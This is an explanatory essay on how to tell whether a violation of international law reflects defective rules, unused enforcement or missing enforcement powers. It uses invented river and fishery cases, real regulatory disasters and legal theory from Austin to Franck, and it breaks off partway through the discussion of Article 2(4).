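# Legal failure and enforcement failure: explaining violations of international law

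## What is the difference between a failure of law and a failure of enforcement?

International law is the body of rules that states accept as binding in their dealings with one another and, in part, in their treatment of people. States make most of these rules by agreement, and there is no world government to apply them. When something happens that the rules are meant to prevent, such as the poisoning of a shared sea or a secret weapons programme, commentators often say that international law has failed. They can mean either that the rules were inadequate, or that the rules were adequate but a state broke them and nobody was able or willing to stop it.

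Suppose two rivers, the Osk and the Velm, each run through several countries. On each, a factory owned by the upstream government releases nine tonnes of mercury in a year, and the fishery downstream collapses. On the Osk, the law failed, because the treaty among the river states allows ten tonnes a year and the upstream state complied with it. On the Velm, enforcement failed. The treaty there caps releases at one tonne, low enough for the fish to survive, and inspectors from a joint river commission measured the nine tonnes. The commission could have cut the upstream state's share of the electricity from a common dam, but it voted to do nothing because most of its members buy gas from that state.

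People downstream would probably call both events violations of the river treaty, though only the Velm saw one.

The Osk is a case of *legal failure*, in which the rules would not have prevented the harm even if every state had obeyed them. The Osk's limit was too lax, but rules can also fail to cover the conduct (the treaty caps mercury and the factory switches to cadmium) or the actor (the upstream state never joined). The Velm is a case of *enforcement failure*, because the rules forbade the release and somebody had the power to detect it and respond but didn't use it. It would still be an enforcement failure if one member had blocked the vote, or if losing some electricity had been too small a penalty to deter the release.

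Now suppose another river, the Tarrow, has the same strict cap as the Velm, but its treaty creates no commission, gives nobody the right to take samples on upstream territory and attaches no consequence to a breach. Nine tonnes flow down it too. The upstream state has disobeyed the treaty, but the treaty is also defective, because it forbids the conduct without giving anyone the means to detect it or respond. This is a case of *missing enforcement powers*. Real cases mix these causes, and the next section sets out a test with several steps for separating them.

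### Where the rules come from and whom they bind

Nearly all the obligations that matter here come from treaties and custom. A treaty is an agreement between states that binds those that join it. Custom is unwritten. *The Sovereigntist Premise of Hathaway and Shapiro's Outcasting* (2011), a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, quotes a definition under which a customary rule arises when states generally and consistently follow a practice out of a sense of legal obligation. Custom can therefore bind a state that has signed no treaty on the subject.

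In many cases, the question of enforcement never arises because no rule binds the state. A state that stays out of a treaty can do what its members have renounced without breaking the treaty. Unless customary international law forbids the same conduct, the result is a legal failure.

Companies and armed groups are difficult cases because states built international law mainly for themselves. Its rules mostly reach private actors through whichever state has power over them, for example through legislation. *Various Means of Enforcement in International Law* (Iwasawa, 2023) describes how countries differ on whether a treaty has domestic legal force without legislation. In France, Germany and Japan, it does. In the United Kingdom and Scandinavia it doesn't, so a treaty affects companies there only once parliament has passed a statute.

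International law can also reach private conduct indirectly, by requiring the state to prevent or investigate it. Diakonia's *Enforcement of International Law*, a guide from a Swedish aid organisation, gives the example of a death in a fight between two gangs. The state holds the obligation concerning the right to life and may breach it by failing to investigate the killing seriously. Individuals, however, answer directly for a short list of international crimes (genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression), and the laws of war bind armed groups as well as armies. Companies have hardly any direct obligations, so if no rule puts a duty on the state where a company operates, international law does not cover the company's conduct.

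### Breach and state responsibility

A state breaches international law when its conduct does not conform to an international obligation binding on it. The law of state responsibility sets out when conduct counts as a state's own, when it is a breach, and what legal consequences follow. The standard statement of this law is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission, the United Nations body that codifies international law, worked on the articles for nearly fifty years. They are not themselves binding, but lawyers regard many of them as a record of customary international law.

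Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it under international law breaches an obligation in force for it at the time. Conduct includes omissions, and the Commission notes that cases about them are at least as numerous as cases about acts. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the ICJ held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, of mines in its waters and did not warn other states. In 1980, the court held Iran responsible for its authorities' inaction over the seizure of the United States embassy in Tehran.

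The definition does not generally require damage or intent. A state that promises to enact a uniform law but does not is in breach even if no one is harmed. Particular rules can require intent, as the definition of genocide does. A state also cannot plead its own law as an excuse. Germany tried this after it refused a ship, the *Wimbledon*, passage through the Kiel Canal, citing its neutrality orders. In 1923, the ICJ's predecessor ruled that the orders could not override the Treaty of Versailles.

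The responsible state must stop the violation and make reparation by restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation or giving some other satisfaction, such as an apology. These duties apply on the Velm because the factory belongs to the government, which makes its conduct the state's, and its nine tonnes exceed the limit of one. The conduct on the Osk is also the state's, but it breaches no obligation.

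In this body of law, the Commission uses "attribution" narrowly, for the step of attaching an act or omission to a state, which settles who acted. The question in this reference is whether to blame a violation on the rule or on its enforcement, and the articles deliberately leave that question out. Roberto Ago, the Italian jurist who gave the articles their basic structure, insisted on separating the definition of a rule from the decision whether a state has violated it. The articles therefore take the existing rules as given, good or bad, and deal only with conduct that those rules prohibit. A lawyer who applied them correctly to the Osk would find nothing wrongful. The same lawyer would find a breach on both the Velm and the Tarrow, but the finding would not show that one river had an idle commission and the other had no commission at all.

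### Enforcement without a world police

No standing force makes states obey international law. Some governments insist that no state should take on that role. Massoud (2026), in *Only UN Security Council has legal authority on war and peace*, reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council in January 2026 that no country has the right to act as "international police". Enforcement falls instead to various courts, injured states and organisations, each with its own limits.

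Iwasawa considers domestic courts the most fundamental means of enforcement. Where international law has force inside a country, judges there can strike down government acts that conflict with it. They can also use treaties to interpret ordinary law. Japanese courts, for example, have used the convention against racial discrimination to interpret what counts as a tort, a civil wrong between private parties.

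International courts need the consent of the states concerned to hear a case. A state can bring another before the ICJ only if the other has agreed, either in advance or for that case, so a state that expects to lose can often avoid the court by withholding consent.

An injured state may also take countermeasures, suspending an obligation of its own towards the wrongdoer until the wrong stops. According to Iwasawa, countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury and must not involve force or violate fundamental human rights, and the injured state must first call on the offender to comply and offer to negotiate. Whether uninjured states may take countermeasures too is unsettled. The Commission left the question open in 2001, although Western states had embargoed Argentine imports after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982.

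A state may take countermeasures only in response to a breach. The fishing state on the Osk may not use them, because nobody has legally wronged it. It can only resort to retorsion, which means unfriendly acts that break no rule, such as cutting voluntary aid. On the Tarrow, countermeasures are available in principle, since general law supplies them where a treaty is silent. In practice, though, general law is worst at filling gaps in detection. The downstream state would have to show how much mercury left the factory, and it has no right to take the sample it would need.

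The United Nations Security Council has the strongest powers. It can order trade bans, asset freezes and travel bans that bind every UN member, and it can authorise force. By Iwasawa's count, it had imposed binding non-military measures in only two cases before 1989, Southern Rhodesia and South Africa, but many followed in the 1990s. However, any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a decision. In September 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres blamed paralysis in the Council for an environment of impunity, in an interview published in The New Indian Express' *Preparing to leave office, with world beset by problems, UN chief talks* (2026). The article cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the United States' attacks on Iran, both by permanent members. Guterres repeated the complaint in Doha on 5 December, according to ABC Color's *Guterres denuncia "un entorno de impunidad"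 y pide respetar el derecho internacional* (2026).

A vetoed sanction counts as an enforcement failure on the definitions above, because the power to impose it exists and one state blocks its use. But it fits this category imperfectly, because the veto is a rule of the United Nations Charter, and amending the Charter requires the consent of the five states that hold the veto. So even when the rule against invasion is sound and the failure lies in enforcement, the only complete fix is to change the rules.

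Exclusion is the least familiar form of enforcement and probably the most common. Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) argue in *Outcasting* that people who see no enforcement in international law are looking for police and prisons, when much of it is enforced by exclusion. They call this outcasting, which means "denying the disobedient the benefits of social cooperation and membership". Domestic law has used it too, in medieval Iceland, which had no police, and in the Catholic Church's canon law. International organisations usually leave the exclusion to their members. When a state loses a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) and does not comply, the WTO lets the winner withdraw trade concessions. The Velm commission's power over the dam is a simple form of outcasting.

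Hathaway and Shapiro acknowledge that outcasting works only where there are benefits of cooperation to withhold, favours powerful states over weak ones, and cannot physically stop anything. It also depends on members continuing to value their membership. In *The International Legal Order is Broken*, Bradlow (2026) attributes the WTO's current paralysis to its most powerful members losing confidence in the trading system they created.

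Hathaway and Shapiro also describe an "enforcement chain", a sequence in which the first rule governs conduct and each later rule enforces the one before. For example, a driver may not park by a hydrant, must pay a ticket for doing so, and may have the car impounded by the city if the ticket goes unpaid. The idea helps distinguish the two river cases. The Velm's chain is complete, but nobody used it to enforce the rules. The Tarrow treaty has a rule governing conduct but no further rule to enforce it.

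Much day-to-day enforcement is milder than this. States report on their own performance, a practice that dates from the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919, and inspectors visit under some treaties. Environmental agreements often have "non-compliance procedures", which a struggling state can start against itself. Iwasawa explains that the wording is gentle because states often fall short of environmental obligations for lack of money, administrators or technical skill, so the usual response is advice and assistance.

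### Compliance, effectiveness and enforcement

Compliance, effectiveness and enforcement are different things, though people tend to use the words loosely. Compliance means that an actor's conduct matches what a rule requires, whatever the reason. Effectiveness is how far the rule changes behaviour, or reduces the harm it targets, compared with what would have happened without it. Enforcement is what others do to bring about compliance.

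Russia's record under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, shows that a state can comply with a treaty without being influenced by it. Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, points out that the treaty measured cuts against emissions in 1990, before the Soviet economy collapsed. Russia had already achieved huge reductions by the time it ratified, for reasons unrelated to the treaty.

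A human rights treaty may be effective even when compliance is low. A government that ratifies one and still mistreats prisoners is in breach, but if it mistreats fewer of them than it would have without the treaty, the treaty has worked to that extent. Meyer cites research by Beth Simmons, who found that ratification can improve practice where a country has independent courts and an organised public. Even large-scale enforcement may not bring prompt compliance. The Security Council banned trade with Iraq in August 1990, days after the invasion of Kuwait, and authorised force that November, but Iraqi troops were still in Kuwait at the end of the year.

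A good compliance record can therefore hide a legal failure, and the Osk's record is perfect. Meyer also warns against the opposite inference. Treaty language is often vague, and states sometimes depart from one reading of a rule to win acceptance of another. Apparent disobedience may be an argument about what the rule is. The distinction between a failure of law and a failure of enforcement then becomes unclear, because the parties have not settled what full obedience would require.

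### Why the diagnosis decides the remedy

The wrong remedy would fail on each river. More inspectors on the Osk would only find that nine tonnes is within the limit of ten. The upstream state on the Velm already ignores its cap and would ignore a stricter one too. The Velm needs pressure that its members are willing to apply, or money if the upstream state cannot afford the filters. The Tarrow needs a new text, but its limit can stay the same, so the negotiators should focus on sampling rights and consequences.

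Different institutions deal with the two kinds of failure. Courts apply the law, and Iwasawa notes that they are poorly suited to a dispute in which one party is "seeking an amendment, not an application, of the law". That party needs to negotiate, perhaps with a mediator.

The same disagreement appears in the current argument over international law as a whole. In the United Nations' *‘Law of the Jungle’ Replacing Rules-Based Order, Secretary-General Warns*, the record of the January 2026 debate, Guterres mostly blames disobedience, and asks states to keep their promises and accept the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction. Bradlow puts more weight on the law's content, which in this account drifts further from the state of the world until it has to adapt. They may both be right, about different rules. The prohibition on invading a neighbour is already about as clear as it can be, so better drafting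 would not help Ukraine. On climate change and pandemics, where Bradlow finds the response inadequate, many of the obligations are so loose that a state can comply while doing very little.

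## How can one tell which failure a violation shows?

Guterres and Bradlow judged international law as a whole, but it is easier to diagnose one violation at a time, using a fixed series of questions that begins with the rule and ends with the violator. International lawyers do not seem to have published a step-by-step test of this kind. The six questions below combine research on why social programmes fail with research on why regulators fail to prevent disasters, and adapt both to a system in which states choose many of the rules that bind them.

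### The six questions

1. Did the rule bind the actor? If not, this is a legal failure. The state never joined the treaty, say, or the actor is a company and no state had a duty to control it.
2. Did the rule, with its exceptions, forbid the conduct? If not, this is also a legal failure. The limit was too lax, the rule covered a different activity or an exemption applied.
3. Did anyone have the power to detect the conduct? If not, the treaty has missing enforcement powers, and the parties need rights to inspect or to demand information.
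4. Did anyone have the authority to respond? If not, enforcement powers are again missing, but the parties need to agree on consequences.
5. Did the holders of these powers use them, and was the response strong enough to deter an ordinary violator? If not, this is an enforcement failure.
6. If so, did this violator lack the capacity to comply, or gain more than it lost? A violator without the capacity needs money or technical help, and punishing it harder is pointless. If it gained more than it lost, the response was too weak for this case, which makes it an enforcement failure after all. If neither is true, the breach may have been a mistake or a disagreement about meaning, or one of the earlier answers may be wrong.

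The test applies to one actor and one rule at a time. When a private trawler overfishes, a fisheries treaty normally binds the state whose flag the trawler flies, not the company that owns it. The test then applies to the flag state, and its second question becomes whether the treaty obliged that state to control its boats.

The first "no" identifies the failure, but the remaining questions are still worth answering because they can reveal another. On the Osk, the first "no" comes at the second question, because a limit of ten tonnes permits nine. If the river states lower the limit to one tonne but their treaty has no inspectors or penalties, the Osk will have an enforcement failure like the Tarrow's, and the mercury may keep flowing.

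Read literally, the fourth question would usually get a "yes", because general international law lets an injured state take countermeasures unless the treaty excludes or restricts them. It is more useful to ask whether anyone with a reason to act had a lawful response that could have made a difference. Often nobody does. If a government mistreats its own citizens or pollutes an ocean that belongs to no one, it may be hard to identify an injured state, and the law is unsettled on what other states may do. The third question, read literally, can get a "no" too easily, because breaches are sometimes detected by means the treaty doesn't provide. For example, a state can photograph another's missile silo by satellite without any right to inspect it.

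### The full-compliance check

The six questions classify conduct but don't show how much that conduct mattered, since a state may break a rule that would have failed even if everyone had obeyed it. The *full-compliance check* addresses this by estimating how much of the harm would remain if every party had obeyed every rule. That remaining harm is due to the content or reach of the law, and the rest is due to disobedience.

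*Regulatory failure* (van der Heijden, 2022), a review of the academic literature, gives an example from domestic food regulation in the United States, where a salmonella outbreak in 2009 officially killed nine people and sickened 700. The regulation allowed producers to test the same products several times, so a producer could keep testing an infected batch until one test wrongly came back negative. A company could therefore comply with the testing rule and still sell contaminated food. More inspectors checking for compliance with that rule would have found nothing wrong.

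The full-compliance check is harder to carry out than measuring compliance, for which one needs to know only what the rule requires and what the parties did. Meyer points out that one can judge effectiveness without knowing what the rule requires, by asking whether the law changed behaviour. The full-compliance check needs both the content of the rule and a causal estimate of what would have happened if everyone had followed it. Nobody observes that outcome, so the result always depends partly on a model.

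### What the test draws on

Evaluators of social programmes have distinguished two kinds of failure since at least the 1960s or 1970s. *Evaluation Research* (Chatterjee, Olsen and Holland, 1976) describes an early model by the sociologist Edward Suchman, in which a programme's activity should start a causal process, which should in turn produce the desired effect. If the activity does not start the process, the programme has failed. If the process runs but the effect does not follow, the theory behind the programme was wrong.

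Funnell and Rogers (2011), in *The Essence of Program Theory*, call these implementation failure ("not done right") and theory failure ("done right but still did not work"). They illustrate the difference with an invented programme called An Apple a Day, which gives each participant seven apples a week to improve their health. Suppose an evaluator compares the participants with a control group and finds no difference in health. The idea may be wrong, or the apples may have arrived unripe, or people may have left them in the bowl. The evaluator can only tell by recording each step on the way to the outcome. If the theory is that apples work by supplying vitamin C, the possible patterns are these:

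| Apples delivered | Apples eaten | Vitamin C raised | Health improved | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | Implementation failure |
| Yes | No | No | No | Engagement or adherence failure |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Theory failure, early in the chain |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Theory failure, late in the chain |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Consistent with the theory |
| Yes | Yes | In some cases | In some cases | Partial theory failure |
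| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Theory failure, with health improving by another route |

A treaty has a similar chain. States join it and obey it, the harmful activity declines, and the river or fish stock recovers. Disobedience is like people not eating the apples, and legal failure is like people eating them without benefit. Funnell and Rogers add that the dose may be at fault, if vitamin C rose too little to matter. The Osk's limit of ten tonnes has this fault, since limiting mercury was the right idea but the number was wrong. The last row resembles the position under the Kyoto Protocol of Russia, whose emissions fell for reasons unrelated to the treaty.

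Collins notes in *Program theory* that an evaluator can use the table only if someone has collected the vitamin C levels. This matters more for treaties than for health programmes, because participants in a programme have little reason to lie about what they ate, while a government may have good reason to hide its factories. Without inspection rights, a treaty's members lack both a means of deterring breaches and the data they would need to learn why the treaty failed.

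The questions about powers draw more on studies of regulatory disasters. *Learning from Regulatory Disasters* (Black 2014) examines five cases in Britain, New Zealand and the United States, each of which an independent body had investigated at length. Black defines a regulatory disaster as one that arises at least partly from the design or operation of the system meant to prevent it. Several of the six questions have the answer "no" in at least one of these cases.

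In 2010, a blowout at the Macondo oil well killed eleven people and spilled about four million barrels into the Gulf of Mexico. American offshore rules were highly prescriptive and outdated, so the industry's deep-water drilling techniques were in effect unregulated. The answer to the second question is therefore no. The same year, an explosion at the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand killed 29 people. The government had cut the inspectorate's funding and merged it into the Department of Labour, leaving two mining inspectors for the whole country. Inspectors had the legal power to detect dangerous conditions, but there were too few of them to make much use of it. In Britain, the Financial Services Authority had wide powers over the Royal Bank of Scotland, which needed a £46 billion bailout in 2008. The regulator felt unable to interfere much with the bank's business model because politicians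 wanted to preserve London's position as a financial centre. This was an enforcement failure, and the idle commission on the Velm had a similar motive.

The first step in the test is to ask whether the law binds the state, because one cannot assume this between states as a domestic regulator usually can for a mine or a bank on its own territory.

Different rules can fail in different ways in the same explosion. A fertiliser plant in West, Texas, blew up in 2013. According to Scientific American, its managers had never registered its ammonium nitrate with the Department of Homeland Security, although the stockpile was 1,300 times the amount that triggers a mandatory review. They had also told the Environmental Protection Agency that the plant carried no risk of fire or explosion. Texas regulators knew about the ammonium nitrate, but their inspectors imposed only light penalties. So the federal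 rules depended on the company to report itself, while the state had the information and did little with it. The full-compliance check is uncertain here, because registration would only have led to a review, which might not have prevented the explosion.

### An invented fishery

Suppose several states fish the same stock of cod, and scientists estimate that boats can take 800 tonnes a year without depleting it. The states' treaty sets a total quota of 1,000 tonnes, but this year boats caught 1,500 tonnes. A newspaper reports that the catch was 500 tonnes over the quota and calls for more patrols.

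The catch was 700 tonnes above what the stock can bear, and those 700 tonnes have four sources.

| Source of the excess | Tonnes | Diagnosis | Tonnes left under full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota set above the sustainable catch | 200 | Legal failure: limit too lax | 200 |
| Boats from states outside the treaty | 200 | Legal failure: actor not bound | 200 |
| Catches under an exemption for research | 100 | Legal failure: conduct permitted | 100 |
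| Members fishing over their quotas | 200 | Disobedience | 0 |
| Total | 700 | | 500 |

If every member had obeyed every rule, the boats would still have caught 1,300 tonnes, 500 too many. The newspaper's patrols could remove at most 200 tonnes of the excess. To deal with the rest, the members would have to lower the quota, end the exemption and persuade the outsiders to join. Bringing in the outsiders would help only if their shares came out of the existing quota instead of being added to it.

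The last four questions divide the 200 tonnes of disobedience. Suppose one member's trawlers took 150 tonnes and patrol boats filmed them. The treaty's commission could have closed the other members' ports to the trawlers but did not, so these 150 tonnes are an enforcement failure. The other 50 tonnes went onto freighters at sea, which nobody has the right to board. These 50 tonnes are due to missing enforcement powers, and the members would need to amend the treaty before any patrol could help.

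The total of 500 tonnes is more certain than its breakdown. The table attributes 200 tonnes to the quota because the quota was 200 tonnes above the sustainable catch. But if the members knew that outsiders and research boats would take 300 tonnes regardless, they could have set the quota at 500 and, with full compliance, kept the total to 800. On that view, the quota was 500 tonnes too high and accounts for the entire legal failure. Neither version is wrong, but they differ over whether the members or the outsiders should have caught less to allow for the other's catch.

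### Causes that interact

Adding up tonnes works only if each tonne does the same damage and nobody changes their behaviour in response to anyone else. Real fish stocks can collapse suddenly. Suppose this one collapses when the catch passes 1,300 tonnes. Full compliance would have kept the catch at 1,300 and saved the stock, so under the full-compliance check the collapse is due entirely to disobedience. If the catches were the same but the stock collapsed above 1,100 tonnes, it would have collapsed even with full compliance, so the collapse would be due entirely to the law.

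If the threshold is 1,300 tonnes, the stock would have survived if the members had stopped cheating, if the outsiders had stayed in port, or if the quota had been 800 tonnes and everything else had stayed the same. Any one of these changes would have been enough, so each cause seems fully to blame. If the threshold is 1,100 tonnes, no single change would have been enough, and by the same reasoning none of the causes seems to blame. In such cases, it is better to estimate the catch under each reform and each combination of reforms than to assign percentages of blame.

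One cause can also lead to the other. Members may cheat because they see outsiders fishing the same water without limits, in which case bringing in the outsiders would reduce the cheating too. Or, if members close their ports to trawlers that exceed their limits, the owners may register those trawlers in a state outside the treaty. The 200 tonnes would then move from the table's fourth row to its second, and the total catch would still be 1,500 tonnes.

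Regulatory failures usually seem to have several interacting causes. Van der Heijden coded 38 published studies of regulatory failure for fourteen possible causes. Half of the studies reported four or more, and only three reported a single cause. Enforcement shortfalls appeared in 18 studies and design flaws in 16, and Van der Heijden concludes that regulatory failure is not an "either/or" issue. The sample is loose because the studies do not share a definition of regulatory failure, but the Macondo disaster fits the pattern. According to Black, the regulator there also collected royalties from the drilling it was supposed to make safe, and when it tried to tighten the rules, industry, Congress and the White House budget office blocked it. The same pressures that weakened enforcement also helped keep the law out of date.

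None of this makes the six questions useless, but one should expect several "no" answers and treat the first as the place to start.

### Unclear rules

The second question may have no settled answer. If the cod treaty limits each member's "catch", it may be unclear whether the word includes fish that crews throw back dead. Suppose the members' extra 200 tonnes were all such fish. The members broke the treaty only if "catch" includes them. Otherwise, all 700 tonnes of the excess are due to legal failure. The diagnosis depends on a question of interpretation that perhaps no court has answered, and such ambiguity is itself a common cause of breach.

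Deliberate evasion raises a similar problem. Regulators speak of "creative compliance" when a company follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. Van der Heijden classes this as a failure of implementation but adds that it could also be one of design, and gives Volkswagen as a case that went further. The company installed a device that reduced its cars' emissions only during laboratory tests. One could blame the regulators for not repeating the tests elsewhere, or the test for being so easy to recognise. Where the rule is ambiguous, it is best to apply the diagnostic test to each plausible reading and report all the results. If the readings lead to different diagnoses, the first remedy is to clarify the text.

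### Enforcement clauses are law too

Every enforcement power rests on a rule. The Velm commission could cut off electricity only because the river treaty gave it that right, so almost any weakness in enforcement could be described as a weakness in the law. Under the full-compliance check, the loss of the fish on the Tarrow counts as a result of disobedience, although the remedy is a better treaty. Missing enforcement powers therefore need a category of their own, because counting them as legal failure would suggest that the limit was wrong, and counting them as enforcement failure would suggest that somebody failed to act.

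Evaluators of social programmes faced the same difficulty. Chatterjee and colleagues discuss a programme in Florida, designed with the help of 33 organisations, to coordinate care for patients leaving state mental hospitals. Only 36.3 per cent of the patients in the programme's county had contact with a community service within a month, against 81.3 per cent in a similar county with no coordinator. More of them returned to hospital, 46.9 per cent against 38.5 per cent. Chatterjee and colleagues argue more generally that when a programme fails to start the process it was meant to start, this is a reason to doubt the theory behind it as well as the way staff carried it out. Funnell and Rogers make a similar point about a programme that delivers apples. If the apples arrive but people don't eat them, this suggests that the programme's designers were wrong about how to change what people do.

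Drafters can also set the right limit in a treaty but be wrong about how to get states to obey it. Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, compared two international rules against deliberate oil pollution by tankers. One required owners to install specified equipment, and the other required operators to limit their discharges. Both rules gave shipping companies strong economic reasons to cheat, and both applied to the same countries over the same period, but compliance with the equipment rule was much higher. Mitchell therefore attributes the difference to the design of the rules. Someone applying the six questions would probably attribute an illegal discharge to enforcement failure or missing powers, when the better remedy was a different kind of rule.

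According to Volts, a podcast on energy and climate, Cynthia Giles, who ran enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency throughout Barack Obama's presidency, thinks companies break environmental rules on a huge scale and more enforcement can do surprisingly little about it. Giles thinks officials should instead write rules that make compliance the default, and the first chapter of Giles's book, *Next Generation Compliance* (2022), is titled "Rules with Compliance Built In". Giles's argument concerns domestic regulation, where the government can already inspect and fine companies, so enforcement can presumably do even less between states.

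Taken too far, though, the argument would make every breach a drafting error, because one can always imagine a rule that nobody would have broken. It seems reasonable to blame the design only if a workable alternative was available when the parties wrote the treaty. The discharge limit that Mitchell studied meets that condition, since the same countries had also accepted the equipment rule. The ban on invading a neighbour probably doesn't, because nobody has proposed a wording that would have made invasion impossible.

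### Hindsight

Once a disaster has happened, the precautions that would have prevented it look obvious. Bennear (2017), in *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret*, observes that inquiries into disasters all too often find that policymakers allowed too little for extreme events, or that regulation or its enforcement was insufficient. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, a commission found that the levee system's designers had planned for "standard" hurricanes rather than the most severe storms.

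*The Regulatory Blame Game* (2012), by the American legal scholar Cary Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, describes a political dispute over this kind of diagnosis. Contaminated steroids from a Massachusetts pharmacy had caused hundreds of cases of fungal meningitis and dozens of deaths. One congressman told the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the outbreak was "a complete and utter failure" by the agency. The FDA blamed its "fragmented" and "ambiguous" legal authority. In the terms used here, the congressman diagnosed an enforcement failure and the agency diagnosed a defect in the law, and each chose the diagnosis that blamed someone else. International organisations have the same incentive to say that their members never gave them enough power, and the members may prefer to say that the organisation did not use the power it had.

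Coglianese thinks that politicians are too quick to propose structural reform, and warns that "Sometimes the problem lies with leadership, not laws." Sometimes neither leadership nor the law is at fault, because a society that wants petrol accepts some risk of oil spills, just as it accepts some road deaths by letting drivers go faster than five miles an hour. *Oversight in Hindsight* (Coglianese and Carrigan, 2012) develops the argument at greater length. As The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Regulations in the Wake of Disaster* (2013) summarises it, disasters can happen even when regulations function perfectly, so lawmakers should establish whether anything in the system broke down before deciding how to fix it.

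This applies strongly to international law, since most treaties reduce a risk without eliminating it. Hindsight is most misleading on the fifth question, because a response that failed to stop a violation will always look too weak afterwards. If that alone were proof, every persistent breach would be an enforcement failure by definition. It is fairer to judge the response by what the people responsible knew at the time and whether similar pressure had worked on similar states. Some surprise was reasonable at Buncefield, a British fuel depot that exploded in 2005 and another of Black's cases. Investigators found that the release of petrol vapour had been predictable, but the pressure of the explosion was far greater than anyone would normally have expected, and they could not fully explain it.

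### One violation and the whole record

The six questions explain a particular event. They are little help in judging whether a treaty works overall, because breaches attract more attention than ordinary obedience. The cod treaty's members took 200 tonnes over their quota this year. If they caught 3,000 tonnes a year before the treaty and nothing else explains the fall, the treaty has more than halved their total catch, including research catches, despite the cheating.

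To judge a whole regime, one needs something to compare it with. Van der Heijden notes that when a government claims a regulation succeeded, journalists and politicians ask what would have happened without it, but they often skip this question when they themselves claim that a regulation has failed.

Some writers have nonetheless judged a whole area of law. Forced Migration Review, a journal on refugees and displaced people, assessed the Guiding Principles on Internal Displacement, a set of standards for people who have fled their homes but remain in their own country. It found gaps that the six questions would class as legal failures. Human rights law does not traditionally bind non-state actors, and states can derogate from it, suspending some of its protections in an emergency. But the journal considered disrespect for the existing law a much bigger problem, and endorsed a finding by Francis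 Deng, the United Nations envoy on the subject, that implementation "is more urgent than legal reform". That judgement covers many countries over many years. The case of a single village driven from its homes by a militia might instead show a legal failure, because the first question would be whether human rights law bound the militia at all.

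## Does a rule that is often broken stop being law?

Deng prefers implementation to reform, which assumes that the rules still exist. The six questions rest on the same assumption, because they cover whether a rule bound the actor but not how years of disobedience may have affected the rule. If enough breaches can end a rule, an enforcement failure can become a legal failure without anyone changing the text. Some critics go further and think international law never had binding rules, since nobody can force a state to obey them.

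### Law without a sovereign

The best-known argument that international law is not really law comes from the English legal philosopher John Austin, in *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832). Austin held that law in the strict sense consists of commands that political superiors set for political inferiors. In each command, a sovereign expresses a wish and threatens a sanction against anyone who ignores it. States have no sovereign above them, so Austin put international law in the same class as social etiquette and called it "positive morality". If Austin was right, there is no point in asking whether the law or its enforcement failed, because there was no law.

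One reply is that domestic law often goes unenforced as well. *The Enforcement Critique and Its Selective Application to International Law*, an article in a University of California, Davis law journal, points out that American police cleared about half of major crimes or fewer between January 2021 and January 2026. That figure overstates enforcement, because a crime can count as cleared even if the arrest leads to no conviction. Yet nobody concludes that robbery is legal in the United States. The comparison counters the view that law must be well enforced, but it doesn't quite answer Austin, because a country that enforces its laws poorly still has a sovereign.

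Constitutional law is a closer parallel, because it binds the government that commands the police. Glennon (2018) writes in *Utopian Quibbling* that the American law professor Jack Goldsmith thinks the uncertainties about the United Nations Charter's rules on war differ little from those about war powers under the United States Constitution. Americans still regard their constitution as law, although no higher power could make the president and Congress obey it.

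The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen distinguished a norm's validity from its "efficacy", a distinction missing from Austin's definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pure Theory of Law* explains that a norm is valid if it belongs to a system of norms in force at a given place and time, and has efficacy if people generally follow it. A speed limit, for example, remains valid even when some drivers exceed it. Kelsen counted international law as law, but called it "primitive" because injured states have to apply the sanctions themselves, a classification that *Hans Kelsen, international law and the 'primitive' legal order* (Edwards, 2025) discusses. But he also thought that a rule loses its validity once people stop following it altogether. The distinction therefore refutes the claim that a broken rule is not law, but does not settle how many breaches would end a rule's validity.

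H. L. A. Hart, another English philosopher, rejected the idea that law consists of commands. He thought a legal system combines primary rules, which impose duties, with secondary rules, which settle what counts as a rule, how to change it and who decides disputes. *Is international law truly 'law'?* (2025), an essay in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, argues that international law has all of these. The statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) lists the sources of law, states change the law by making treaties, and courts and arbitrators apply it. Hart himself doubted that international law had a single test of what counts as a rule, but he still thought its rules could bind states, since governments appeal to them when they make claims and admit faults.

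Domestic law is an imperfect comparison because states make customary international law partly through their own conduct. States that break a customary rule are therefore among those that can change it, whereas burglars have no say in whether burglary is a crime, however often they commit it.

### Franck, Henkin and Glennon

Lawyers have argued about this mostly in connection with Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which forbids states to use or threaten force against another state's territory or independence. The Charter allows two exceptions, for self-defence against an armed attack and for force that the Security Council authorises. A government may also invite foreign troops onto its own territory. Customary law contains the same ban, or one very close to it.

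Franck (1970), in *Who Killed Article 2(4)?*, argued that states had destroyed the UN Charter's ban on force within twenty-five years. He pointed out that both superpowers, Britain, France, India and North Korea were using force illegally more and more often. The Charter's drafters had been thinking of open invasions like those of the 1930s, but governments now often fought by arming rebels in other countries, which made it hard to establish who had attacked first. Nuclear missiles made it seem unreasonable to wait for an attack, and the American ambassador described the 1962 blockade of Cuba as "anticipatory" self-defence. The superpowers also claimed special rights within their own blocs. When the United States sent troops to the Dominican Republic in 1965, President Johnson said the goal was to help prevent another Communist state in the hemisphere. Three years later, after the Soviet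 invasion of Czechoslovakia, *Pravda* wrote that the country was responsible to all the socialist countries as well as to its own people. Franck concluded that national self-interest had usually won out over treaty obligations.

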